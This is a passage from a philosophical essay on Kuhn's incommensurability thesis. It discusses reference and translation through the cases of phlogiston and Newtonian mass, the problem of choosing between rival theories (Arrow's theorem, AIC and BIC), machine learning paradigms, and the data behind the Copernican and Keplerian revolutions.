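Davidson also objected that Kuhn described the old sciences very well in "our post-revolutionary idiom". Hilary Putnam was harsher in 1981, writing that it was "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo's notions were incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length.

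Sankey replies that translation fails between the special vocabularies of two theories, and that English contains both vocabularies. His example, taken from Feyerabend, is the medieval notion of impetus, an inner force that keeps a thrown stone moving. A writer can explain impetus in English without expressing it in Newton's terms, and then show that Newton's principles rule it out, because under them steady motion needs no force.

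Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, accepted that historians enlarge their language by adding old words to it, though they must keep the old and new words apart, as any bilingual does. One might object that an enlarged English is still English, so the old theory can be translated after all. Sankey replies that the theory still cannot be translated into the language as it was before the addition. That seems right, but it makes untranslatability relative to a vocabulary at a given time, which is a weaker claim than "different worlds" suggested.

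Davidson's discussion of partial failure bears more directly on Kuhn, who never claimed that translation fails completely. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a yawl. He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. Interpreters assume that people are mostly right and adjust the meanings they assign to words accordingly. Davidson concluded that no general principle or evidence can force us to say that a difference lies in concepts rather than beliefs.

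In the yacht example, reinterpreting one word makes the companion's remark true. This doesn't work for "phlogiston", because any modern term put in its place makes some of the old chemists' central claims false or unintelligible. Davidson seems right that there is no sharp line between changing a belief and changing a concept, but there could still be clear cases of each.

### Different meanings, same things

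If two theories give their words different meanings, it is hard to see how they can contradict each other or, if they don't, why anyone has to choose between them. Sankey, in *Incommensurability and Theory Change*, calls this the rivalry objection. In 1967, Israel Scheffler proposed a solution using Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's sense and its reference, the thing it picks out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. An astronomer who says that the morning star has a moon contradicts one who says that the evening star has none, whatever each means by the name.

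Scheffler's point holds only if terms keep their reference when theories change, and Kuhn thought that they sometimes do not. If a word refers to whatever fits the description scientists associate with it, then a new theory that changes the description will usually change the referent too. Cummiskey (2010), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, quotes Putnam's resulting worry that if none of the theoretical terms of fifty years ago referred to anything, then probably none of today's do either.

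Putnam and Saul Kripke developed a different account, the causal theory of reference. On this theory, someone introduces a word in the presence of samples, and the word then refers to whatever is of the same kind as those samples. Later speakers inherit the reference through a chain of use, even if their beliefs about the kind are badly wrong. On Putnam's account, "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750, although nobody knew its composition.

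Kuhn thought the theory worked very well for proper names and nearly as well for "gold". Apart from impurities and forgeries, people have applied "gold" to the same samples for centuries, and modern chemists can identify those samples by their atomic number, 79. He denied that it worked for "water", at least as chemists used the word. Ice and steam are also H₂O, but in 1750 chemists took water to be an elementary body that was essentially liquid. To pick out what they called water, a modern chemist has to say "liquid H₂O". That description combines two properties, and the theory does not determine which is essential.

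During the chemical revolution of the 1780s, the difference between solid, liquid and gas stopped being a difference between chemical kinds. According to Kuhn, chemists then had to change the samples they used to teach many basic terms, all at the same time, which he called "redubbing". McDowell argues that Kuhn was therefore never simply an opponent of the causal theory of reference, which Kuhn praised as a great advance. To use the theory against Kuhn, a critic has to show for each historical case that no redubbing took place.

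The causal theory must also rely partly on descriptions. Sankey points out that any sample belongs to several kinds at once, so pointing at a tiger does not settle whether the new word means tigers, cats or animals. Terms for unobserved things also need a description, because there may be nothing to point at. Sankey therefore favours a mixed theory. On this view, some terms change their reference, but two theories about the same domain always overlap enough in reference for scientists to compare them. He concludes that the semantic form of incommensurability has "collapsed".

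### What Priestley was talking about

Phlogiston is a good test of that verdict. Priestley called his new gas "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with its phlogiston removed. Since there is no phlogiston, the phrase should refer to nothing. Yet Priestley collected the gas, tested it on mice and breathed it himself, and he said many true things about it. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Dephlogisticated*, in the 1810 edition, identified this air as "the same with oxygen gas of modern chemistry".

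In 1978 the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that what "dephlogisticated air" refers to depends on how the speaker fixes its reference on each occasion. When Priestley reports how it felt to breathe dephlogisticated air, he means the gas he inhaled, so the phrase refers to oxygen. When he means whatever remains after phlogiston has left the air, it refers to nothing. Kitcher called the range of ways a community can fix a term's reference the term's "reference potential", and Kitcher (1982) built a general account of conceptual change around this idea, with genes as the main example.

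The proposal explains how Lavoisier could learn from Priestley's experiments while rejecting his theory. It also avoids implying that every term scientists introduced with a false description fails to refer. For example, Lavoisier thought of oxygen as a principle of acidity, but hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen.

But it is often hard to say which kind of use a sentence contains. Suppose a phlogiston chemist writes that a candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air because such air readily takes up phlogiston. The observation seems to be about oxygen, while the explanation depends on the theory, yet the phrase "dephlogisticated air" occurs only once. The chemist would have seen no reason to divide his uses of it into two groups.

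Kuhn replied to Kitcher in the 1983 paper. He accepted that historians can often say in modern terms what an old expression picked out, but he denied that preserving reference is enough for translation. If a translator writes "oxygen" in one line and something else in the next, the reader can no longer see that the author was applying a single idea, or why he took one statement to support another. The two theories of how a metal turns into its calx, the powder left after roasting, show what gets lost:

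metal = calx + phlogiston

metal + oxygen = calx

Phlogiston theory treats the metal as the compound, whereas oxygen theory treats the calx as the compound. Knowing that "dephlogisticated air" sometimes refers to oxygen is not enough to translate one account into the other.

Still, the phlogiston and oxygen theories correspond in a regular way. Wherever the older chemist says that phlogiston leaves a metal, the modern one says that oxygen joins it. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, find substantial structural continuities of this kind between the theories. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that the phlogiston theory correctly described part of the world's causal structure, and that this matters more than whether its terms referred. The correspondence fails for the weight that metals gain when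 oxygen joins them.

Kitcher and Kuhn both seem to be right, because they are answering different questions. Shared reference lets chemists compare many of Priestley's reports with Lavoisier's, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks rival theories have no common subject. But shared reference is not enough to let them restate the phlogiston theory in modern terms.

### Newton's equations at low speed

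In physics, the old theory seems to survive as a special case of the new one. At low speeds Einstein's equations turn into Newton's, so it is tempting to say that Newtonian mechanics is simply a part of relativity. Kinetic energy, the energy a body has because it is moving, is a convenient example. In special relativity, for a body of mass m moving at speed v, it is

Eₖ = mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1),

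where c is the speed of light. For small x, one can expand the square root as a series:

1/√(1 − x) = 1 + x/2 + 3x²/8 + …

Putting x = v²/c² gives

Eₖ = ½mv² + (3/8)mv⁴/c² + … = ½mv²(1 + ¾v²/c² + …).

The first term is Newton's formula. For a 1,000-kilogram car travelling at 30 metres per second, it gives 450,000 joules. The next term adds only about three billionths of a joule, because v/c is about 10⁻⁷. No ordinary measurement would detect the difference. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, however, the relativistic value is more than three times Newton's.

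Kuhn accepted this kind of derivation in 1962 but denied that it yields Newton's laws, because the symbols in the result still stand for Einstein's quantities, even where the numbers agree. He later added that the deepest change was in the vocabulary of space and time and spread from there to terms like "mass". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feyerabend also held that mass, length and time in Newton's theory are incommensurable with their relativistic counterparts.

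To check this for mass, one can compare the laws that govern it. In Newton's theory the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, and nothing changes it except adding or removing matter. In relativity a body's mass also depends on its internal energy. Heating a kilogram of water from freezing to boiling point adds about 420,000 joules and raises its mass by about five billionths of a gram, although no matter has entered. The total energy of a moving body is

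E = mc² + ½mv² + …,

and the first term remains when the speed falls to zero. Nothing in Newton's mechanics corresponds to it.

Newton's mass also had two properties that relativity assigns to different quantities. It was the same for every observer, as rest mass is, and it gave a body's momentum when multiplied by its velocity, as "relativistic mass", m/√(1 − v²/c²), does. For the car, the two quantities differ by about five parts in 10¹⁵, so everyday experience would not have forced anyone to say which they meant. Sankey counts partial reference among the kinds of overlap that are sufficient for comparing theories, and Newton's "mass" looks like an example.

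Another of Kuhn's arguments starts from how students learn the word "mass". Some first measure mass by how much a body accelerates under a known force, and then discover the law of gravity by observation. Others could start from gravitational attraction and then discover Newton's second law. If the moon strays from its predicted path, the first group can consider changing the law of gravity but cannot change the second law without changing what they mean by "mass". For the second group it is the other way round. Kuhn held that nobody can give up both laws and still be talking about Newtonian mass.

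He also admitted that most students learn the word in several ways at once, and that physicists can revise some of the laws without losing the vocabulary. He thought there was no definite answer to how many laws they can revise, just as there is none to whether one could play chess without the queen.

Recovering Newton's equation explains why his physics works so well but does not recover his concept of mass. Even so, the case for untranslatability looks weaker for mass than for phlogiston. A physicist who says "Newton thought heating a body leaves its mass unchanged, but it doesn't" is correcting him on a point he could have understood.

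### Whether a few episodes support a general thesis

Even if phlogiston is a convincing case, it is only one. Mizrahi (2015), in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, argues that taxonomic incommensurability has neither valid deductive support nor strong inductive support. The deductive argument would start from the fact that kind terms change their reference between theories, but this does not imply incommensurability. For example, "planet" stopped applying to Pluto in 2006, yet the old and new vocabularies remained easy to translate. Kuhn's fuller condition, that the old and new kinds partly overlap and are subject to conflicting laws, avoids this problem, but then historians have to find out how often it holds.

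The inductive argument for incommensurability generalises from episodes such as the chemical revolution. Mizrahi replies that other episodes do not show the discontinuity Kuhn described. Bryant (2018), in *Each Kuhn Mutually Incommensurable*, finds Mizrahi's critique useful for exposing the assumptions behind such arguments, but doubts that many people hold the view he attacks. Mizrahi names only two authors who write as if Kuhn had discovered incommensurability.

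The counterexamples refute the claim that every major change in science produces incommensurability, but not the weaker claim that some changes do, which a single good case would establish. In 1990 Kuhn made a change of classification part of his definition of a revolution. The counterexamples cannot refute that definition, because an episode without such a change does not count as a revolution.

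Patton (2015), in *Incommensurability and the Bonfire of the Meta-Theories*, defends the thesis as an inference to the best explanation. Scientists within a paradigm have to solve problems by its rules, and incommensurability arises when those rules change. She adds that there is no good argument for the thesis without this priority of paradigms. Mizrahi replies that such an inference is "easier said than done". Scientists may talk past each other because they are stubborn or have seen different experiments, and a defender has to show that incommensurability explains the record better than such alternatives.

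Marcum (2015), in *What's the Support for Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis?*, holds that the historian's own experience of reading old texts supports the thesis, in addition to argument. Kuhn had such an experience with Max Planck's early papers on radiation, which refer to an "energy element" hν, where ν is a frequency and h a constant. Modern readers take this to mean an indivisible packet of energy, but some passages make no sense on that reading. Kuhn concluded that before 1907 Planck was only mentally dividing a continuous range of energy, and the passages then began to make sense.

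This is real evidence that historians had misread Planck, because a new reading that solves one puzzling passage might easily have failed on the next. But Kuhn explained the older meaning in a sentence of ordinary English, so further argument is needed to show that it cannot be translated into the language of later physics.

Kindi (2015), in *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn's Model*, rejects the terms of the whole debate because she does not regard Kuhn's model as an empirical hypothesis. But a model that needs no support from history cannot show how common incommensurability is.

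### A local thesis that comes in degrees

Sankey calls incommensurability "an idea whose time has passed". Yet he accepts that translation can fail between the special vocabularies of two theories, and that scientists may be able to state a truth in one theory that they cannot express in the other. Like Kuhn, he denies that this prevents them from comparing the theories. Much of their disagreement is about whether such a limited phenomenon should be called incommensurability. Patton (2018), in *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice*, keeps a modified form of incommensurability and agrees that the strongest version of Kuhn's account is "steadfastly local".

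Disagreement remains over how the comparison works. In a passage that McDowell quotes, Kuhn says that if two beliefs cannot be stated in one language, nobody can compare both directly with the same observations. He still thought that the reasons for choosing between them rest mostly on observation. Sankey thinks overlapping reference makes the comparison straightforward. Sankey is probably right about reports on a particular bottle of gas, but Kuhn's caution seems justified for claims about what metals are made of.

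The surviving thesis therefore applies to particular groups of terms, and to different degrees. "Gold" has kept almost all its samples. "Mass" has kept its values at everyday speeds but not all its laws. Chemists have moved "water" to a different place in their classification, although a longer phrase still picks out the old samples. "Phlogiston" has no modern equivalent, and historians have to learn it along with its theory. How much a term has changed depends on which samples it keeps, which laws still hold of it, and how many other terms people must relearn with it.

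## Choosing between rival theories without a common rule

Chemists in the 1780s could agree about what happened in a bottle of gas and still prefer different theories. Methodological incommensurability concerns how scientists choose between theories when they agree on the results. In 1962 Kuhn said so little about how they make this choice that critics accused him of making it "a matter of mob psychology". Kuhn answered in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that scientists do share standards, but these leave room for disagreement.

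### Kuhn's five values

Kuhn named five characteristics of a good theory. An accurate theory agrees with existing experiments and observations. A consistent one contradicts neither itself nor the accepted theories of related subjects. A theory has broad scope if it reaches well beyond the facts it was designed to explain, and it is simple if it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected. A fruitful theory leads scientists to new phenomena, or to new relations among known ones.

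Each of these criteria is imprecise, and they often conflict. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted physics relied on a stationary, central earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Whether simplicity favoured Copernicus depended on what one counted. Computing a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain roughly why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, while Ptolemy needed two. Kepler and Galileo cared about the number of circles, but most professional astronomers spent their time computing positions.

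Kuhn concluded, in a line that Sankey quotes, that such criteria "function not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it". In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher John Norton objects that the word "values" suggests scientists can choose their criteria as they please. On Sankey's less permissive reading of Kuhn, the shared standards rule out any theory that meets few or none of them, and reasonable scientists can disagree only about the theories that remain.

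The Copernican case also suggests that disagreement can be useful. Kuhn points out that if nobody had found other reasons to prefer sun-centred astronomy, nobody would have made the improvements that eventually made it more accurate than its rival. A method that scored theories only by their fit to the observations of 1580 would not have ranked the sun-centred theory higher, even though it later fitted best.

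### Changing the standards one at a time

If each paradigm brings its own standards, supporters who use those standards to defend it seem to be arguing in a circle. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied in 1984 that this objection treats a paradigm as a package that scientists must accept or reject as a whole. He separated it into theories, methods and aims, and argued that scientists can revise one of these while relying on the others. *Laudan's Model of Axiological Change and the Bohr-Einstein Debate* describes beliefs about all three, on this view, as "cut from the same piece of empirical cloth".

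As Sankey explains, Laudan treats a standard as a means to an end, so scientists can find out from experience whether it works. Suppose doctors want to know which drugs work, and they compare patients who take a drug with patients who take nothing. They then discover that many patients improve after taking a dummy pill. Because they want to know whether the drug itself works, they now have a reason to change the method and give the comparison group a dummy pill.

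Aims are harder to test in this way. Physicists who mainly wanted accurate predictions had good reason to stop requiring a mechanism for gravity, because the theory without one predicted so well, but those who mainly wanted to know what causes gravity did not have that reason. Laudan thought people could criticise aims too, for example by showing that nobody knows how to achieve them. Sankey adds that some critics object to any test of standards by past success, because it already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Even if Laudan can answer them, he has shown only that changes of standard can be rational. Two scientists with the same aims and methods may still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

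### Three theories, three values and a cycle

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, noticed that "there is no algorithm for theory choice" can mean two things. Kuhn meant that there are many acceptable rules for combining the values and no neutral way to pick one. The phrase could also mean that no rule is acceptable, which is more worrying. Okasha found an argument for this second possibility in a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. The theorem applies if one treats each value as a voter who ranks the theories from best to worst.

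Suppose three theories, A, B and C, compare as follows:

| Place | Accuracy | Scope | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

A majority vote among criteria can fail to pick a best theory. If theory A beats B on accuracy and simplicity, B beats C on accuracy and scope, and C beats A on scope and simplicity, the rankings form a cycle and no theory beats both of the others.

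One could instead give two points for each first place and one for each second. Every theory then gets three points, so this method at least produces a ranking, a three-way tie. But suppose C turns out to have less scope than thought and drops from second to last on that value, making the order B, A, C. A then has four points, B three and C two. A has moved ahead of B, although their order relative to each other is the same as before on every value.

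Arrow proved that some such trouble is unavoidable. If there are at least three theories, no rule that works only from rankings by a finite number of values can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces an overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are.
- **Weak Pareto.** A theory that beats another on every value also beats it overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two theories depends only on how the values rank those two.
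- **Non-dictatorship.** No single value settles every comparison in which it favours one theory.

Majority voting violates the first condition and the points system violates the third.

### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem does not apply when there are only two theories, because a majority vote among the values then meets all four of its conditions. Kuhn's main examples are choices of this kind, between Ptolemy and Copernicus or between phlogiston and oxygen. Okasha replies that many scientific choices involve more candidates, as when climate scientists compare models. Even the chemical revolution looks less like a choice between two theories if one counts the many versions of phlogiston theory.

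One could also let accuracy decide every case and use the other values only to break ties. This violates the fourth condition, though a strict empiricist might not mind. But measurements contain errors, and a theory flexible enough to match every measurement will match the errors too. It will predict new measurements badly, a problem known as overfitting.

Okasha's preferred escape comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A ranking leaves out how much better one theory is than another. Scores can include this, but they help only if one can compare a gain on one value with a loss on another. Suppose that theory S has 10 per cent less scope than theory T but is 15 per cent more accurate. One rule multiplies the two ratios:

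0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035.

The result is above 1, so S wins. A scientist who cares more about scope might square the first ratio:

0.90² × 1.15 ≈ 0.93.

Now T wins. Both rules meet Arrow's conditions, restated for positive scores, and neither depends on the units. Okasha concludes that avoiding Arrow's problem this way seems to bring back Kuhn's, because there are again too many acceptable rules.

Scientists may not have such scores anyway. Okasha doubts that anyone can measure differences in fruitfulness, and Stegenga, in a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, thinks the values are rarely comparable enough. The method in Boyer-Kassem's *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (2026) only requires scientists to grade each theory on each value, using a common scale from "excellent" down to "bad". He imagines an astronomer around 1600 who gives Ptolemy "good" for accuracy, "good" for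 consistency and "fair" for simplicity, and gives Copernicus "good", "bad" and "very good". The middle grades are compared first. Both are "good", so the other grades decide, and Ptolemy wins because his grades lie closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins. The method avoids Arrow's result, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejects the first of Arrow's conditions. Different observations could have changed which of two theories is more accurate, but not which uses fewer circles, so it is unreasonable to demand a rule that works for every conceivable ranking. In Morreau's simple model, with seven theories and two values, Arrow's condition covers more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, of which at most 511 can occur.

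Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted the point about simplicity but replied that a similar impossibility might hold for the smaller set. He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark, who found that acceptable rules exist when there are two values, one of them fixed, and no ties. But for at least one pair among any three theories, a single value decides the outcome. Even with the simplicity ranking fixed, majority voting can still produce the cycle in the table if the observations lead to the accuracy ranking shown there. Morreau also proved that a related impossibility returns if the rule must treat all theories alike and the theories are varied enough.

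Arrow's theorem therefore seems less of a threat to scientific revolutions than it did at first. Scientists in a revolution may have only rough rankings, as Okasha allows, but they are often choosing between just two theories. When there are many candidates, as in curve fitting, scientists usually have numerical scores.

### Statistical model selection

Statisticians already use rules that trade accuracy against simplicity at a stated rate. They measure a model's fit by its likelihood, the probability it gives to the data actually observed, and its simplicity by the number of parameters that one can adjust. Two of the best-known rules are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

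AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations, and L the likelihood after one has chosen the best-fitting values for the parameters. Lower scores are better. Suppose two models compete to describe the same 100 observations:

| Model | Parameters | ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −100 | 206 | 213.8 |
| Second | 6 | −96 | 204 | 219.6 |

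AIC selects the second model and BIC selects the first. The second model's better fit lowers its score by 8 under either criterion. Its three extra parameters raise the score by 6 under AIC (2 each) and by about 13.8 under BIC (ln 100, or about 4.6, each).

The criteria differ because statisticians designed them for different purposes. AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source. BIC approximates a comparison of how probable the models are given the data, assuming they were equally probable beforehand. More data can remove the disagreement. If the second model kept the same average advantage per observation, BIC would also select it from about 200 observations, when its advantage in fit would be 16 points and the penalty for its extra parameters would be 15.9.

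Either criterion is an algorithm for choosing between theories, within limits. Once scientists have agreed on a purpose, they no longer have to weigh simplicity by personal judgement. They can also run simulations to check which criterion serves that purpose better, which is the kind of test Laudan wanted. But they must first choose the purpose. Okasha also notes that many other rules are conceivable, although there are sophisticated arguments that Akaike's is the correct one. Neither criterion measures a theory's consistency with the rest of science or its fruitfulness, and astronomers disagreed about Copernicus partly on those grounds.

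### When likelihoods cannot be compared

There is a deeper limit. One can compare two likelihoods only if both theories assign probabilities to the same outcomes, described in the same way. Even a change of units matters. Suppose the 100 observations are lengths, and somebody scores one model on lengths in centimetres and the other on lengths in metres. Probability per metre is 100 times probability per centimetre, so the second model's ln L rises by

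100 × ln 100 ≈ 460,

which swamps the real difference of 4. This mistake is easy to correct because everyone knows how to convert metres into centimetres. When two theories are taxonomically incommensurable, some of their descriptions have no such conversion.

Bayesian statistics has the same limit. It combines a theory's prior probability, meaning how plausible it was before the evidence, with the likelihood:

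P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E),

where T is the theory and E the evidence. Scientists can express Kuhn's values through the prior, and may do so differently. But E still has to be something to which both theories give a probability.

Lavoisier's theory implied that a roasted metal would gain the weight of the oxygen it absorbed. The phlogiston theory assigned no probability to any particular weight until a chemist assumed a weight for phlogiston, and different assumptions gave different likelihoods. Lavoisier's theory, in turn, assigned no probability to the resemblance among metals. Comparing the theories only on outcomes that both predicted would leave out much of what each side thought important. Astronomers could compare Ptolemy's theory with Copernicus's more easily, because both predicted where Mars would appear.

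### Feyerabend's crucial test

Feyerabend used Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny grains in a liquid, as an example of how an experiment can decide between theories that share no predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he borrowed the example from the physicist David Bohm.

The second law of classical thermodynamics says that no process can simply draw heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn it all into work. The rival kinetic theory explains heat as the motion of molecules. In 1905 Einstein used it to calculate how far molecular impacts should carry a grain suspended in a liquid. Along any one direction, the average squared distance is

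⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN),

where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, t the time, η the liquid's viscosity, a the grain's radius and N the number of molecules in a mole. A grain a thousandth of a millimetre across, in water, should typically move about six thousandths of a millimetre in one minute, and only twice as far in four. If matter were continuous, N would be infinite and the grain would stay still.

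Jean Perrin tracked such grains through a microscope and found that they moved the distances Einstein had predicted. From these distances he calculated that N is about 7 × 10²³, close to the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³. This successful prediction strongly supported the kinetic theory. The theory also described the jitter in a way that made it evidence against classical thermodynamics. It held that the grains move by taking energy from the heat of a liquid at uniform temperature, which the second law in its strict form forbids. Nobody compared likelihoods, because classical thermodynamics gave no probabilities for how far a grain would move.

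Feyerabend argued that physicists could not have found directly that Brownian motion violates the second law of thermodynamics. They would have had to measure the tiny amount of heat that the liquid loses as a grain speeds up, and the same molecular motion would disturb any thermometer they used. Some physicists suspected a conflict before Einstein's paper. Henri Poincaré remarked in 1904 that Brownian motion seems to turn heat into motion, contrary to the second law. But he was discussing work by Louis Georges Gouy, who already attributed the motion to molecules, so his remark supports Feyerabend's view that the rival theory was needed to find the violation.

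The example fits Feyerabend's sweeping version of incommensurability less well. Perrin's test was persuasive because supporters of both theories could accept a plain report of how far a grain had moved in a given time. If every such report had changed its meaning with the theory, a supporter of classical thermodynamics seems to have had little reason to care about the result. Feyerabend's model works better if incommensurability is local, as Kuhn came to think.

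### Machine learning's own standards

Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when they compare learning methods. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that a "model-type", such as neural networks or decision trees, works in some ways like a paradigm. Researchers commit to one because of a striking success, extend it to new problems, and may blame failures on a shortage of data or computing power. Their commitment also affects which tests they think are important.

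Dotan and Milli's main example is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images. From 2010 to 2017 it was the basis of an annual competition to name what each image showed. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin, and many researchers concluded that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was the most promising approach. But deep learning does best with large amounts of data, and the competition supplied an unusually large amount. Other methods can do better when data are scarce. If one method is ahead with a thousand examples and another with a million, researchers cannot say which is better until they decide how much data a fair test should provide. Dotan and Milli argue that the success of deep learning led the field to favour tests with abundant data and computing power.

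They add that this choice favours organisations that can afford large computers, encourages the collection of personal data, and leads to more energy use than a test that rewards small models. A researcher may reject the test because of these social consequences without being wrong about the results.

Dotan and Milli note that a model-type is not a theory, so the comparison with Kuhn is only partial. Everyone who entered the ImageNet competition used the same images and labels. Supporters of rival methods could therefore agree about the score and disagree only about how much it mattered, which is methodological incommensurability without taxonomic incommensurability.

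Laudan's approach can settle some of this disagreement. In 2020, Dotan and Milli could still list logical reasoning among the things that deep learning did less well than its rivals. Neural networks have since become much better at it, which counts as a success even by the standards of people who had preferred other methods. But someone who objects to the energy that large networks use can accept every test result and still prefer a smaller model of another type.

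## What data contributed to four earlier revolutions

Copernicus, Kepler, Planck and Einstein each helped replace a scientific framework, and historians know a good deal about the data each of them had. For each case, one can ask how much data there was, whether it contradicted the old theory, whether the new concept came from fitting the data, and what persuaded other scientists.

### Copernicus and the planetary tables

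Kuhn wrote in 1962 that Ptolemy's astronomy was a "scandal" before Copernicus. On his account, astronomers kept adjusting its circles, and its complexity grew much faster than its accuracy. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, looked for this crisis and could not find it. He calculated the planets' actual positions in the sixteenth century and compared them with predictions from the period by Johannes Stoeffler, who used Ptolemy's theory, and Johannes Stadius, who used Copernicus's. The errors were about equally large. Either theory could put Mars about 5° from its true position, ten times the width of the full moon.

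Gingerich also found that Stoeffler was still using Ptolemy's original scheme, with a single epicycle (a small circle whose center moves around a larger one) for each outer planet. Nobody had added extra circles, and astronomers before 1450 had little reason to because they had recorded so few observations. Copernicus needed 18 circles and Ptolemy 15 to compute longitudes, which are the positions of the sun, moon and planets along the zodiac.

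Griffiths, in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?*, replies that Kuhn never equated complexity with the number of circles, and that Copernicus was also reacting to a rival school, one of whose members needed 79 nested spheres. That is fair, but Griffiths also checked Kuhn's source for the growing complexity and found it did not support Kuhn. The errors for Mars can hardly have caused a crisis either, because almost nobody knew about them. The worst ones lasted a few weeks and came back every 32 years. Gingerich says no one had apparently noticed them for centuries until the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe did in 1593.

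Tycho's notebooks complicate the view that Copernicus brought no gain in accuracy. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* tallies Tycho's comparisons of both theories with his own observations. For the longitudes of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, Copernicus came closer in 116 of 148 comparisons. Ptolemy came closer in 54 of 73 for the sun's longitude and in 84 of 132 for the latitudes of the same three planets. The essay concludes that astronomers had a good, purely observational reason to adopt Copernicus's theory.

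The counts overstate the evidence because Tycho often repeated a comparison within days, when the errors had barely changed. For Saturn, Copernicus's tables were more accurate in all ten comparisons in 1591, mostly by nearly three degrees. Ptolemy's were more accurate in all fifteen in 1600, but never by more than five arcminutes, or a twelfth of a degree. Copernicus's tables therefore had a real advantage for some planets in some years.

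Better tables were still not evidence that the earth moves. Let **p** be a planet's position and **e** the earth's, both measured from the sun. An astronomer on the earth sees the planet in the direction

**p** − **e**.

Copernicus produced this by moving both bodies round the sun. Tycho proposed a third system, in which the sun circles a stationary earth and the planets circle the sun. The sun is then at −**e** from the earth and the planet at **p** from the sun, which again gives **p** − **e**. Ptolemy's arrangement amounts to

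λ(**p** − **e**),

with a separate positive number λ for each planet, and λ changes the planet's distance but not its direction. With suitable numbers, all three systems can therefore match the same record of directions. Tycho knew his own comparisons better than anyone and kept the earth still.

Copernicus's rearrangement, which also made the earth a planet, left him no λ to choose, so the observed directions fixed the size of every orbit relative to the earth's. Gingerich thinks this unity motivated him more than any failure of prediction. In his preface, Copernicus compared the older astronomy to a monster whose limbs are well drawn but do not belong to one body. Gingerich points out that this lack of unity, if it was a crisis, had lasted since about AD 150.

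Measuring the distance to Mars could have counted against Ptolemy, who placed Mars always beyond the sun. In Copernicus's and Tycho's systems, Mars sometimes comes much closer to Earth than the sun does, and it should then shift slightly against the stars between evening and morning as the observer's position changes. Tycho tried hard to detect this shift. According to the American Physical Society article *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse*, he had no chance, because the solar system was twenty times larger than anyone thought and the shift was too small for the naked eye. Evidence that ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement came only with the telescope, when Galileo saw in 1610 that Venus goes through a full set of phases. Tycho's system predicts the same phases as Copernicus's, so this observation did not decide between them.

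Many astronomers used Copernicus's models without accepting his cosmology. Tredwell and Barker give the example of Erasmus Reinhold, who computed the standard Copernican tables in 1551. Later historians wrongly thought he believed the earth moved.

### Kepler and eight arcminutes

Kepler began working with Tycho in 1600 and took over his observations when Tycho died the next year. They were the most accurate anyone had made, and Tycho had followed the planets all round their orbits, whereas earlier astronomers had mostly observed them at a few special points. The Tufts University lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014) describe how Kepler started from only twelve oppositions of Mars, the moments when the earth lies directly between Mars and the sun. At an opposition Mars lies in the same direction from the earth as from the sun, so the earth's own motion does not distort the direction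 observed.

Kepler gave Mars a circular orbit with the sun off centre and an equant, a point inside the circle from which the planet seems to move at a steady rate. He chose four oppositions, adjusted the model through at least seventy trials until it fitted them, and then tested it on the other eight. The largest error was 2 arcminutes and 12 arcseconds, about the limit of Tycho's accuracy. Anyone judging the model by longitudes alone would have accepted it. *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse* mentions that Tycho already had a theory that fitted oppositions to about two arcminutes but failed for latitudes.

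Kepler continued because he wanted one model to give the planet's true path, including its distance from the sun. His model put the centre of the circle more than 0.6 of the way from the sun to the equant, but the distances he worked out from other observations put it halfway. When he moved the centre to the midpoint, the distances matched but the longitudes were off by up to 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the moon's apparent width. Earlier astronomers, who expected errors of around 10 arcminutes, would have accepted this. Kepler trusted Tycho's measurements, and wrote that these eight minutes had led to "a total reformation of astronomy".

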